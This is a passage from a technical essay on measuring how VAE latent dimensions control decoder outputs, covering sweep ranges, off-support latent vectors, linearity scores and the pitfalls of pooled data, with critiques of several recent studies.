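*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* sweeps latent dimensions from 1.5 times the minimum to 1.5 times the maximum observed over a batch of 128 images, instead of from −3 to 3, because some dimensions of its VAEs had a standard deviation much smaller than 1. This range depends on the batch size. The largest of 128 standard normal values is typically about 2.6, which gives a sweep to 3.9, while a batch of 10,000 would give a sweep to about 5.8. The rule also works only when the values lie on both sides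 of 0. If they all lie between 1 and 2, the sweep runs from 1.5 to 3 and misses the values below 1.5. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles as limits would avoid both problems.

In 2026, Roy and colleagues proposed a calibrated range, which extends three effective deviations either side of the posterior mean. The effective deviation of dimension $d$ is

$$\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_d = \max\big(\mathrm{std}_x[\mu_d(x)],\; \bar\sigma_d\big)$$

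where $\mathrm{std}_x[\mu_d(x)]$ is the standard deviation of the posterior means across the dataset and $\bar\sigma_d$ is the typical posterior deviation, which they compute from the encoder's log variances. Taking the larger of the two keeps the sweep from shrinking to almost nothing. The posterior means of a collapsed dimension all lie near 0, and the posterior deviations of an informative one can be tiny, but the two seldom happen together.

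The table shows the resulting sweeps for two dimensions. One is informative, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 and posterior means that have a standard deviation of 0.995 across inputs. The other is fully collapsed. All the sweeps start from an input encoded at 0.

| Rule | Informative dimension | Collapsed dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | ±3 | ±3 |
| Three posterior deviations | ±0.3 | ±3 |
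| Three standard deviations of the posterior means | just under ±3 | almost no movement |
| 1.5 times the extremes of 128 posterior means | about ±3.9 | almost no movement |
| Calibrated range | just under ±3 | ±3 |

For these two dimensions, the calibrated range is almost the same as the fixed range that it was meant to correct.

### Proposition 1 and its limits

Roy and colleagues support calibration with a short result, their Proposition 1, which compares the two ranges for a locally linear decoder. As before, shifts spread evenly from $-a$ to $a$ have an average size of $a/2$ and give a score of about $(\lVert J_d\rVert_1/n)(a/2)$. In the calibrated sweep every shift is $\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_d$ times as large, and so is the score. The slopes cancel in the ratio:

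$$\frac{\mathrm{CES}_{\mathrm{cal}}(d)}{\mathrm{CES}_{\mathrm{fixed}}(d)} \approx \sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_d$$

They conclude that a fixed range overstates a dimension's influence by a factor of $1/\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_d$, or tenfold when the effective deviation is 0.1.

The algebra is correct, but "overstates" is a strong word for the result. A linear decoder responds equally at every distance, so the ratio only reflects how much wider one sweep is than the other. The worry behind calibration was that large shifts produce extrapolation artefacts, which can occur only in a nonlinear decoder, where the proposition no longer holds. Suppose an output is $\tanh(5z_d)$. A sweep over ±0.3 gives an average change of 0.57, and a sweep over ±3 gives 0.95. The fixed range is ten times as wide but raises the score by a factor of only 1.7, because the output levels off.

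The derivation also assumes that the experimenter shifts the coordinate, whereas the 2025 protocol sets it. If the coordinate starts at $m$, with $|m|\le a$, the average distance it moves is

$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}|v-m|\,dv = \frac{(a-m)^2+(a+m)^2}{4a} = \frac{a^2+m^2}{2a}$$

This equals $a/2$ only for an input encoded at 0. For $a=3$ and posterior means with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is about 1.67 instead of 1.5.

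The factor also depends on the norm. The 2025 score squares the changes, so the ratio becomes $(\sigma^{\mathrm{eff}}_d)^2$, and an effective deviation of 0.1 gives a factor of 100.

### Narrow posteriors in a wide aggregate

Roy and colleagues consider a dimension with a posterior variance of 0.01 and state that the fixed range would test it 300 standard deviations from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.1, so for an input encoded at 0, the value 3 is 30 standard deviations from the mean. Dividing 3 by the variance instead gives their figure of 300.

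Thirty deviations still sounds extreme, but it is the distance from one input's posterior, and the decoder trained on the posteriors of all the inputs. The law of total variance gives the spread that it met:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_d) = \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_d^2(x)] + \mathrm{Var}_x[\mu_d(x)]$$

If the aggregate posterior matches the prior, the latent dimension has a total variance of 1 across the dataset, so a posterior variance of 0.01 means that the posterior means have a variance of 0.99. A value of 3 is then three standard deviations from the centre of the aggregate posterior. If the values are normally distributed, about 80 of 30,000 training examples would fall beyond ±3 on each pass through the data.

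The same sum limits the effective deviation. Suppose the posterior variance is $v$ for every input. The effective deviation is then the larger of $\sqrt{v}$ and $\sqrt{1-v}$, which is smallest when $v$ is 0.5 and never falls below 0.71. For a linear decoder and a sweep by shifts, the calibrated score is therefore between 71% and 100% of the fixed one. (If the posterior variance differs between inputs, the limit can be somewhat lower, depending on how one averages it.)

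Roy and colleagues say that effective deviations as small as 0.1 are common under strong KL regularisation, but I don't see why they would be. An effective deviation of 0.1 requires both the posterior deviation and the spread of the means to be 0.1 or less, so the aggregate variance can be at most 0.02. With both at 0.1 and the means centred on 0, the average KL is 1.81 nats, but the dimension carries only 0.35 nats of information about the input. By the decomposition that Lang and colleagues give, the remaining 1.47 nats are the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. Multiplying the encoder's means and deviations by about 7 would remove this divergence, and dividing the decoder's slope by the same factor would leave the reconstructions unchanged. In a β-VAE with β = 4, this would lower the loss by 5.9, so strong KL regularisation should make small effective deviations rarer.

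The dimensions that strong regularisation suppresses revert to the prior, with a posterior deviation of 1, and calibration does not change their scores. Roy and colleagues do not report the effective deviations of their models, so it is unclear how much calibration changed their results. They warn that calibration can fail when a model has not converged and its posteriors are unreliable.

Calibration matters more when training does little to reduce the KL term. Lang and colleagues used values of β between 0.03 and 0.07 for some of their tables. In an ordinary β-VAE with such a value, removing the 1.47 nats of mismatch would lower the loss by only 0.04 to 0.1, so training might never remove it. Their own model also has a target for the KL and penalises deviations in either direction. A mismatch that helps the KL reach the target is therefore not penalised, which may explain why the digit model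 has such a large KL. In models of this kind the aggregate deviation may be far below 1 or well above it, and if it is above 1, a fixed range understates the effect.

A calibrated sweep can take the decoder further from familiar values than a fixed one, because it adds shifts whose size comes from the whole dataset. For the informative dimension in the table above, about 13% of swept values would lie beyond ±3, where a fixed range has none by definition.

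### A worked comparison

The following example compares the rules for two dimensions of a linear decoder. Dimension A has a slope of 1, a posterior deviation of 0.1 and posterior means with a standard deviation of 0.995. Dimension B has a slope of 0.3, a posterior deviation of 0.9 and posterior means with a standard deviation of 0.44. Both have an aggregate variance of about 1. The average effect is the slope times half the half-width of the sweep:

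| Range | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ±3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Per input, ±3 posterior deviations | 0.15 | 0.405 |
| Calibrated, ±3 effective deviations | 1.49 | 0.405 |

The figures for the fixed range apply when the experimenter shifts the latent values. If the experimenter sets the values instead, the figures become 1.67 for A and 0.46 for B. A is more than three times as strong as B in both cases, and also with the calibrated range. With the per-input range, B is 2.7 times as strong as A.

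The reversal has a cause in the way a VAE trains. Suppose the decoder is linear with slope $J$ and treats the output as having noise of standard deviation $s$. The part of the loss that depends on the posterior variance is

$$\frac{J^2\sigma^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 - \ln\sigma^2\big)$$

and it is lowest at $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+J^2/s^2)$. A steeper slope therefore leads to a narrower posterior, and the product $J\sigma$ can never exceed $s$. A per-input sweep measures exactly this product. It shows how much the output varies within the encoder's uncertainty about one input, which training keeps small for every dimension that matters.

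If all outputs had the same noise level, the per-input rule would bring the scores closer together without reversing the ranking. At $s = 0.1$, slopes of 1 and 0.3 would give nearly equal scores of 0.149 and 0.142. The numbers in the example require different noise levels, about 0.1 for the output that A controls and 0.62 for the one that B controls. This could happen with tabular data if the model learns a separate noise level for each column. Per-input sweeps are useful for studying how noise in the latent vector affects a reconstruction, but they are a poor way to rank dimensions by how much they control.

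The calibrated rule is also a little unfair to B, because it uses only the larger of B's two sources of variance. B therefore gets a narrower sweep than A, although the decoder received equally spread values in both dimensions. Using the standard deviation of the aggregate posterior instead, which is the square root of the sum of the two variances, gives both dimensions a deviation of 1. This restores the fixed-range scores and is easier to explain.

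### Ordinary values in unlikely combinations

All these rules set the range for one coordinate at a time, so a sweep can produce a combination of values that no input had, even if each value is common on its own.

Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset, with a correlation of 0.9. A value of 2 is unremarkable for either, but the difference $z_1 - z_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.45. If the anchor has $z_2 = -2$ and the experimenter sets $z_1$ to 2, the difference is 4, almost nine standard deviations from its mean. An experimenter who chooses the range based on $z_1$ alone would not detect this.

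The problem would disappear if every combination of individually possible values were itself possible. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) calls this property factorised support. It is weaker than independence, because dimensions can be correlated as long as every combination sometimes occurs. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that a disentangled representation must have this property, provided that no common cause rules out some of the combinations. A missing combination is therefore a sign of entanglement as well as a problem for sweeps. Strictly speaking, every ordinary VAE has factorised support, since a normal posterior gives every latent vector nonzero density. In practice, one needs a density threshold below which a vector counts as off-support.

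Decoders differ in how well they handle combinations absent from training. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) trained decoders on images of two balls, leaving out every image in which both balls were in the upper half. An additive decoder, which computes a separate contribution from each part of the latent vector and adds them up, could still draw both balls there, but a decoder without this restriction could not. The additive decoder had already learned to draw each ball in the upper half separately, so it only had to add the two contributions. Most VAE decoders are not additive, so sweeping one ball's height could fail at some anchors and work at others.

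Samples from the prior can fall in the same gaps. *InVAErt networks* (2023) uses a VAE to recover the inputs that could have produced a given result. The VAE's aggregate posterior can give some regions much lower probability than the standard normal prior does, and the decoder can produce wrong answers from latent vectors in those regions. Sampling from the prior worked well on simple problems but less well on more complex ones.

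It is harder to predict how bad the output will be. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) attributes failures in controlling text to "vacant" regions, holes in the aggregate posterior that the decoder never learned to handle. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) disputes the word "vacant". It compared sentences decoded from such holes with sentences from an untrained model and found that the holes carried some information from the training text. It also found that the holes form clusters. In a sweep, output from a hole can therefore look partly sensible, and several neighbouring steps may be affected at once.

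### Checking for off-support vectors

The most direct check is to compute the density of each swept vector under the aggregate posterior. The 2019 text study estimated it as a mixture with one component for each of the $N$ training examples:

$$\log q(z) = \log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_k \mathcal{N}\big(z_k;\,\mu_k(x_n),\,\sigma_k^2(x_n)\big)$$

The researchers shifted the encodings of test sentences and found that the shifted vectors had lower densities than the originals, with a gap that grew with the size of the shift. One can turn this into a rule for sweeps by computing the densities of encoded held-out inputs, finding the value that 99% of them exceed, and flagging every swept vector with a lower density. Computing the threshold from training inputs would make it too strict, because each one sits at the centre of its own component.

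It is best to leave collapsed dimensions out of the density estimate, because moving one from 0 to 3 lowers the log density by 4.5 even though the decoder ignores the change. The mixture should also use the full posteriors, not only their means. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (2026) notes that adding the encoder's variance can substantially change how much the regions of different classes seem to overlap, especially near collapse.

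Looking up the nearest encoded inputs is a cruder check, but easier to interpret. One divides each active dimension by its aggregate deviation, finds the posterior means closest to the swept vector, and compares their distances from it with the same distances for held-out inputs. In the correlated example, the vector $(2, -2)$ lies 2.8 units from the diagonal around which the data cluster, while a typical input lies about 0.3 units from it. The neighbours are also real examples, and if the decoded face resembles none of them, the decoder is probably extrapolating.

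Re-encoding needs no density estimate. The experimenter decodes the swept vector, passes the output through the encoder, and checks whether the posterior mean comes back near the value that was set. One shouldn't expect an exact match. In a standard VAE with a linear decoder, a value of $z$ comes back as $(1-\sigma^2)z$, because the encoder shrinks uncertain estimates towards the prior. If the experimenter sets the dimension to 3, a posterior variance of 0.01 gives 2.97 and one of 0.81 gives 0.57, and both are normal. A return of 1.5 in the first case would be a warning. (The latent-response method builds a measure of selectivity on the same operation.)

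A good result from re-encoding is weaker evidence, because the encoder and decoder were trained together and an output that makes no sense may still re-encode well. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* recommends an independent check, which measures how confidently a separately trained classifier classifies the decoded image. Low confidence can come from blur or from a mixture of two classes, so it does not prove that the latent vector was off-support. For physical data, one can test the output against known limits, as Mammen and colleagues did for newly generated trajectories, using limits on friction, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). When a car cut across several lanes to the left, 98.3% of the real trajectories stayed within the jerk limit but only 76.6% of the generated ones did. They attribute this partly to the small number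 of such manoeuvres in the training data. The comparison with real trajectories is essential, because some real drivers exceed the limits too.

A plausible output does not show that the latent vector lies in the region occupied by encoded inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of intervening on a network's internal activations. It measured the Earth Mover's Distance between altered and natural activations, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than this baseline, even for methods that change behaviour as intended with high accuracy. The same test would work for a sweep, by comparing the distance between swept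 vectors and encoded inputs with the distance between two random halves of the encoded inputs.

Sudden jumps in a sweep can be checked separately by dividing the change in output between neighbouring steps by the step size. A spike in this ratio shows that the decoder's output changes abruptly there, either because of a hole in the latent space or because the data contain two separate groups. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) describes a related score that works from inputs to latent codes rather than from latent codes to outputs. It compares the distance between two nearby inputs with the distance between their latent codes, and the paper reports earlier work showing that this score also detects the holes that a density score finds.

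### Reporting the effect as a function of range

A single score doesn't show which range was swept, and ranges can differ widely even within one study. When Lang and colleagues added a quality label to their model of white wines, they swept the label from −3.2 to 3.5 and the latent dimensions from −15 to 15. The variance of the wider sweep is about 20 times as large, so a latent dimension with the same slopes as the label would have entries about 20 times as large in their matrix.

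It is more informative to plot the average effect against the half-width of the sweep, for example at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 aggregate deviations. For a linear decoder and a sweep by shifts, the plot is a straight line through the origin, and the scores from symmetric ranges of different widths are points on it. In the worked example, dimension A's per-input score of 0.15 and fixed-range score of 1.5 lie on the same line, at half-widths of 0.3 and 3.

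A curve also shows when no single ranking exists. Suppose one dimension produces the output $\tanh(5z_1)$ and another produces $z_2$. Over ±0.3 the average effects are 0.57 and 0.15, so the first dimension is almost four times as strong. Over ±3 they are 0.95 and 1.5, and the order has changed. Someone making small adjustments to an output should choose $z_1$, and someone who wants the largest possible change should choose $z_2$. (The range affects linearity scores as well, since most smooth curves look straight over a short enough stretch.)

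Each point on the curve should come with the share of swept vectors that failed the density check. If 2% fail at one deviation and 60% at three, the right-hand end of the curve mostly reflects extrapolation. Deleting the failed vectors creates another problem, because the anchors left at three deviations may differ from those left at one. Plotting the curve with and without the failed vectors shows how much they change it. If there is room for only one number, it should come with its sweep range in latent units and the dimension's aggregate deviation, so that readers can convert it to another scale.

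## Scoring the linearity of the response

A dimension with a linear response is easy to use. If a shift of 1 makes a generated car 2 metres per second faster and a shift of 2 makes it 4 metres per second faster, an engineer can find the shift needed for any target speed by dividing the required change in speed by 2. Researchers use several scores to check for this behaviour, but some can be high even when the response is far from linear.

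### The scores

Every linearity score requires a single number describing the output, and the score depends on which number the experimenter picks. In the images of one blurred dot described earlier, each equal step along a dimension might move the dot the same distance. The dot's position then responds linearly, but the brightness of a pixel on its path rises and falls as the dot passes. The pixel distance from the starting image grows until the dot has left its old position, then stays constant.

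Suppose the sweep uses shifts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ and the chosen quantity changes by $y_1,\dots,y_m$. The most common score fits a line $\hat y = a + b\delta$ by least squares and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean response. This is the share of the response's variance that the line accounts for. The Pearson correlation between shift and response is the square root of $R^2$ with the sign of the slope, so a correlation of 0.7 means that a line explains about half of the variance.

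Some studies instead fit the line to magnitudes, comparing the size of the output change with the size of the latent shift. This is the only option when the output measure is a distance, but it discards the direction of the change.

Spearman's rank correlation is computed on the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, so it equals 1 for any response that always rises, however curved. *MolPaQ*, a 2026 study of a molecule generator, found rank correlations of at most 0.05 in absolute value between one latent dimension and three chemical properties. A U-shaped response could also produce a value near zero, but the paper's scatter plots show no trend of any kind. A related score is the share of steps at which the response does not fall. *FlowSlider* (2026), a study of sliders for editing images, counts a step as a success if the new image matches the text prompt at least as well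 as the previous one and is at least as far from the original.

The last score is the degree of the simplest polynomial that fits. Mammen and colleagues try degrees one to three and choose the lowest with an $R^2$ above 0.95, provided it improves on the degree below by at least 0.5%.

The table gives these scores for four responses, each swept over a fine, even grid from −1 to 1.

| Response | $R^2$ of a line | $R^2$ on magnitudes | Rank correlation | Lowest degree with $R^2$ above 0.95 |
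|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, $\delta$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic, $\delta^3$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 | 3 |
| Step from −1 to 1 at zero | 0.75 | undefined | 0.87 | none up to 3 |
| Square, $\delta^2$ | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 2 |

For the cubic, the variance of $\delta$ is 1/3, the variance of $\delta^3$ is 1/7 and their covariance is 1/5. The squared covariance divided by the product of the variances is 21/25, or 0.84. For the step, the variance of the response is 1 and the covariance is 1/2, so the same ratio is 0.75.

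The step is the most worrying row, because a line explains three quarters of the variance even though a user can't make any intermediate adjustment with such a dimension. The score can be even higher on a coarse grid, such as 0.9 for five values with the middle one halfway up the step. A staircase with $m$ evenly spaced levels of equal width has an $R^2$ of $1-1/m^2$ on a fine grid, so a dimension that takes a molecule from no rings to four in even stages scores 0.96.

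The square shows what magnitudes hide. Its output rises whichever way the dimension moves, so nobody could use small shifts around the anchor to lower it. A line through the signed responses detects this and scores 0, while a line through the magnitudes scores 0.94. (The step has no score on magnitudes because every shift produces a change of the same size.)

### Strength, direction and monotonicity

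A response of $0.001\delta$ has an $R^2$ of 1, and so does a response of $-10\delta$. $R^2$ doesn't measure the strength or direction of an effect, so it is of little use without the slope. For a collapsed dimension it can be meaningless, since the line may be fitted to rounding errors. Experimenters should therefore check the size of the effect before scoring its linearity.

Scores for smoothness and monotonicity can also reward a slider that does nothing. *SliderEdit++* (2026) points out that continuity alone can't distinguish such a slider from a smooth edit, and weights each example by the strength of the finished edit. Under the rule in *FlowSlider*, a slider with no effect would get full marks, because an unchanged score counts as not falling.

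A high $R^2$ also does not guarantee that the response keeps moving in one direction. Consider the response $b\delta + c\delta^2$ over the range from $-a$ to $a$, and let $r = ca/b$ be the size of the curved part relative to the straight part at the end of the range. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+\tfrac{4}{15}r^2}$$

The response reverses direction within the range once $r$ exceeds 1/2, where $R^2$ is still 0.94. At a correlation of 0.71 ($R^2$ of about 0.5), the curve moves the wrong way for the first 37% of the sweep. Even at an $R^2$ of 0.95, the slope at one end of the range is 17 times the slope at the other. Common thresholds allow this much curvature. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 before it summarizes a language model's response curve with a single slope.

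A nonlinear response can be corrected by relabelling the scale so that equal steps produce equal changes, but only if the response never reverses. In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to image editing, using a slider that controls the weight of an added network component instead of a latent dimension. They require the perceptual distance from the original image to grow in proportion to the slider value, and they train the component to avoid three failures: dead zones, where the image barely changes; jumps; and reversals, where moving the slider forward partly undoes the edit. They then remove most of the remaining unevenness by repeatedly splitting the interval with the largest perceptual change and renumbering the scale.

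Their comparison of seven methods shows why evenness and monotonicity need separate scores. FlowSlider was almost as even as their own method, with 0.675 against 0.652 on a score for how much the distances between neighbouring images vary (lower is better). But it did much worse on one of their two scores for reversals, with 0.165 against 0.016. A score based only on step size can't detect when an image moves back and forth in equal steps without making progress.

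### Short ranges make curves look straight

The score for a quadratic response also depends on the sweep range. Because $r$ is proportional to $a$, halving an already short range cuts the unexplained share of the variance to about a quarter of its previous value. For the response $\delta + \delta^2$, a linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.29 over ±3, 0.79 over ±1 and 0.98 over ±0.3.

The score of any smooth response approaches 1 as the range around the anchor narrows, provided the slope there isn't zero, because the linear part of the change shrinks in proportion to the shift and the curved part shrinks faster. The response $\tanh(5z)$ from the previous section is close to a step over ±3, where it scores 0.80, but it scores 0.98 over ±0.3. A quadratic centred on the anchor has zero slope there and scores 0 over every symmetric range. A true jump at the anchor isn't smooth, and its score stays at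 0.75 however narrow the range.

The effect is even stronger in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so a short sweep inside one region scores 1 but doesn't measure the response in the next. A linearity score is therefore hard to interpret without the range of the sweep, and two scores are comparable only if their ranges match.

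### An encoder score above 0.96

The highest linearity scores in the recent VAE literature come from a 2026 study by Roy and colleagues, which compared models of tables and images. They report that linearity "consistently" exceeded an $R^2$ of 0.96. They shifted a group of related input columns, such as a customer's payment records, by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, measured how far the latent vector moved, and fitted a line to the three response magnitudes for each group. They correctly describe the result as a property of the encoder, but a reader looking for evidence about latent dimensions could easily misread it. The study gives no linearity score for sweeps of latent dimensions through the decoder.

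A linear encoder can have a nonlinear decoder. For example, the encoder could compute $z = x$ while the decoder outputs $z^3$. Training for reconstruction discourages this mismatch, but many of the models in this study reconstructed their tables poorly.

The score is also weak evidence about the encoder, because three points can't separate a line from common curves:

| Response magnitude at shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 | $R^2$ of a line |
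|---|---|
| Proportional to the shift: 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Square root of the shift: 0.71, 1, 1.41 | 0.99 |
| Square of the shift: 0.25, 1, 4 | 0.98 |
| Equal increase with each doubling: 1, 2, 3 | 0.96 |
| Cube of the shift: 0.125, 1, 8 | 0.95 |

Only a cubed response would fall below the reported minimum. Squared and square-root responses would both pass as approximately linear, although a shift four times as large has 16 times the effect with a squared response and only twice the effect with a square-root response.

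A better test with the same three measurements is to fit a line to the logarithm of the response against the logarithm of the shift. The slope is 1 for a proportional response, 2 for a square and 0.5 for a square root. It would also help to add a point to the ordinary fit for the zero response at zero shift, which lowers the $R^2$ of the square to 0.92 and that of the square root to 0.90.

The test would still not show whether the encoder responds in the same way to a decrease, because all three shifts are positive. It also measures the response as the length of the change in the whole latent vector, so the lengths could lie on a straight line even if a small shift moved one latent dimension and a large shift moved a different one.

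### The driving study

Mammen and colleagues apply linearity scores to the model's outputs, which is the harder and more useful test. For their ten-dimensional driving model, they correlate each dimension with each physical quantity, fit a polynomial to find the shape of the response, and use the small shifts described earlier, which they call nudges, to measure its size.

Four dimensions stand out, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.87. $z_0$ correlates with the car's initial sideways position, $z_4$ with its change in speed, $z_5$ with its speed at the start and end, and $z_9$ with its final sideways position. The text reports five responsive dimensions, but the table lists only these four. Five may instead be the number of dimension-quantity pairs that have a polynomial fit. The text also describes the responses as clearly monotonic, but a Pearson correlation of 0.71 can't establish that.

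The nudges confirm some of these effects. A shift of 0.2 in $z_5$ changed both speeds by 0.16 of their standard deviation in the data. The same shift in $z_4$ altered the change in speed by 0.14 and the acceleration during the manoeuvre by 0.12. The same shift in $z_9$ altered the final position by 0.11. The table of nudge results does not include $z_0$.

Mammen and colleagues report "global" fits of degree four for all five pairs, with $R^2$ from 0.34 to 0.77. Their stated method stops at degree three and requires an $R^2$ above 0.95. No fit they report reaches that threshold, so degree four is not the lowest adequate degree by their own criterion. They conclude that the mapping is nonlinear and that doubling a shift will not double the response.

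The low $R^2$ values, such as 0.34, suggest that the fit pools many manoeuvres that differ in the other nine dimensions. A decoder gives the same output for the same latent vector, so a sweep from one anchor has no random scatter. The method section lists only six nudge sizes, none larger than 0.5, and a degree-four polynomial without a constant term has four coefficients. It should fit any smooth curve over that range almost perfectly.

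The study's linear probes of single latent dimensions support this reading. They involve no intervention, yet their scores are almost the same:

| Dimension and quantity | Squared sweep correlation | $R^2$ of one-dimension linear probe | $R^2$ of degree-four fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_0$, initial position | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| $z_4$, change in speed | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| $z_4$, acceleration during manoeuvre | – | 0.34 | 0.34 |
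| $z_5$, starting speed | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| $z_5$, final speed | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| $z_9$, final position | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The match extends to the six weak dimensions. Their largest sweep correlation is 0.39, which is 0.15 when squared, and their best one-dimension probe also has an $R^2$ of 0.15. Single-anchor sweeps are very unlikely to produce the same numbers as a regression on the whole dataset, so the correlations and the global fits probably both come from pooled data.

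If so, most of the scatter around the line would come from the other dimensions, and the results do not show that the responses are curved. Going from a straight line to a degree-four polynomial raises $R^2$ by at most 0.02. A linear probe that uses all ten dimensions reaches an $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.96 for the two speeds and the final position, so these quantities are close to linear functions of the latent vector across the dataset. The change in speed and the acceleration during the manoeuvre could be more curved, since nonlinear probes score 0.13 higher than linear ones on them.

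The same suspicion applies to the earlier comparison of probing with sweeping in this model. If the sweep correlations are really probe results, the two methods agree automatically, and their agreement is not evidence of control. The evidence that the decoder uses these dimensions would then come mainly from the nudges, and little evidence would remain that it uses $z_0$.

Mammen and colleagues also fitted polynomials to five quantities separately within each of the six types of manoeuvre. Of the 30 fits, five are linear, eight are quadratic and 17 are cubic. For the final position, a linear fit is enough when a car leaves the lane to the left, but both kinds of multi-lane crossing need a cubic. They report no $R^2$ for these fits, and their method allows no degree higher than three, so some fits may be cubic only because the search stopped there. The results are still consistent with responses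 that differ between types of manoeuvre, which would matter to an engineer even if each response were linear.

The measuring procedure could also cause part of any curvature. The initial and final positions are the two ends of the trajectory, but to measure acceleration, the researchers first divide the manoeuvre into three phases at the points where the car has covered 5% and 95% of its sideways movement. If that movement totals less than half a metre, they divide the time into equal thirds instead. A sweep that crosses this limit could make the measured acceleration jump even though the trajectory changes smoothly.

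### Pooled data and averaged curves

The effect of pooling is easy to calculate. Suppose the response at anchor $i$ is exactly $b_i\delta$, so every anchor's own curve has an $R^2$ of 1, and the experimenter fits one line to all the responses together. With a mean slope of $\bar b$, the result is

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\bar b^2}{\bar b^2+\mathrm{Var}(b_i)}$$

If the slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the pooled $R^2$ is 0.5. If half the slopes are 1 and half are −1, it is 0. A higher-degree polynomial can't improve either score, because the slope varies between anchors.

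This calculation measures each response as a change from its own anchor. If the experimenter pools the raw outputs instead, $R^2$ falls even when all the slopes are equal, because the anchors start from different values. The driving data probably contain both effects.

Averaging the curves before fitting can cause the opposite error. Suppose every anchor's response is a pure step, and the steps' locations are spread evenly over the sweep range. The mean response is then a straight line with an $R^2$ of 1, while the average $R^2$ of the separate curves is only 0.5. An engineer who relied on the mean curve would wrongly expect fine control, because the dimension works like a switch at each anchor.

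Studies of language models often fit a slope to the mean response over many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that this loses information about individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of inputs whose response moves in the wrong direction, which is equally useful for a decoder.

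It is best to fit the response at each anchor separately and then describe how the slopes and $R^2$ values vary between anchors. If the pooled score is low but the scores at individual anchors are high, the response is linear at each anchor, but its slope depends on the other dimensions. If the scores at individual anchors are also low, the response itself is curved or jumps.

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, report some of this variation. They trained a VAE on molecules written as text strings, then moved 50 randomly chosen molecules through its latent space along directions that each combine many latent dimensions, which they took from linear probes. For each direction, they plot the median property value and the range covering the middle half of the molecules. Six properties changed steadily in the intended direction, including the number of heavy atoms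 and a measure of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat.

In their results, a probe's $R^2$ also predicts the shape of the response poorly. The number of rings had a probe $R^2$ of 0.94, higher than for four of the six properties that changed steadily, but its response was less regular, partly because a molecule can't have half a ring. A score for how hard a molecule is to make had a probe $R^2$ of 0.64 and an unstable response. Molecules near the starting point stayed easier to make, while distant ones became harder. If that happens in both directions, the response resembles the square in the first table.

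An older practice is to correlate latent values with attributes of the encoded data. *Attri-VAE* (2022) trained a model of heart scans to make chosen dimensions rise with attributes such as the volume of the left ventricle. For shape and clinical attributes, it reports a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.46 for a β-VAE. The training ordered the encoder's values as intended, but this correlation, like a probe's score, does not test the decoder.

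### Checking a fit

A plot of the residuals, the differences between the responses and the fitted line, often shows more than $R^2$. For a linear response from a deterministic decoder, the residuals should be close to zero everywhere. A quadratic response leaves a U shape, a cubic one leaves a wave, and a step leaves a sudden jump in the middle. These patterns are easy to see even when $R^2$ is 0.95, because subtracting the fitted line removes the large linear trend.

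Held-out grid points test whether the fitted curve predicts values it was not fitted to. Fitting every second point and predicting the points between them exposes a polynomial with too many terms. Fitting the inner half of the range and predicting the ends is a more informative test of the claim that doubling a shift doubles the response. A straight line fits the response $\tanh(5z)$ with an $R^2$ of 0.98 over ±0.3, but a line fitted only over ±0.15 predicts a response of 1.35 at 0.3, almost 50% above the true value of 0.91.

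Confidence intervals for the slope should reflect the variation between inputs. The usual formula treats every decoded output as independent, but the 51 outputs from one anchor are points on the same curve. With 50 anchors whose slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean slope is 0.14. Treating all 2,550 outputs as independent gives a standard error of 0.02, which makes the interval seven times too narrow. To avoid this, one can repeatedly resample whole anchors with replacement, recompute the mean slope each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

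## Variance-based sensitivity indices and interactions between dimensions

If a dimension's slope differs from one anchor to the next, the response may be curved, or there may be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one latent dimension depends on the value of another. Interactions are easy to miss. Suppose a decoder has three latent dimensions and a single output:

$$y = z_1 + 2z_2z_3$$

Sweeping $z_2$ from an anchor with $z_3 = 0$ does not change the output, as with the product $z_1z_2$ earlier. However, for each unit increase in $z_2$, the output rises by 2 when $z_3$ is 1 and falls by 2 when $z_3$ is −1.

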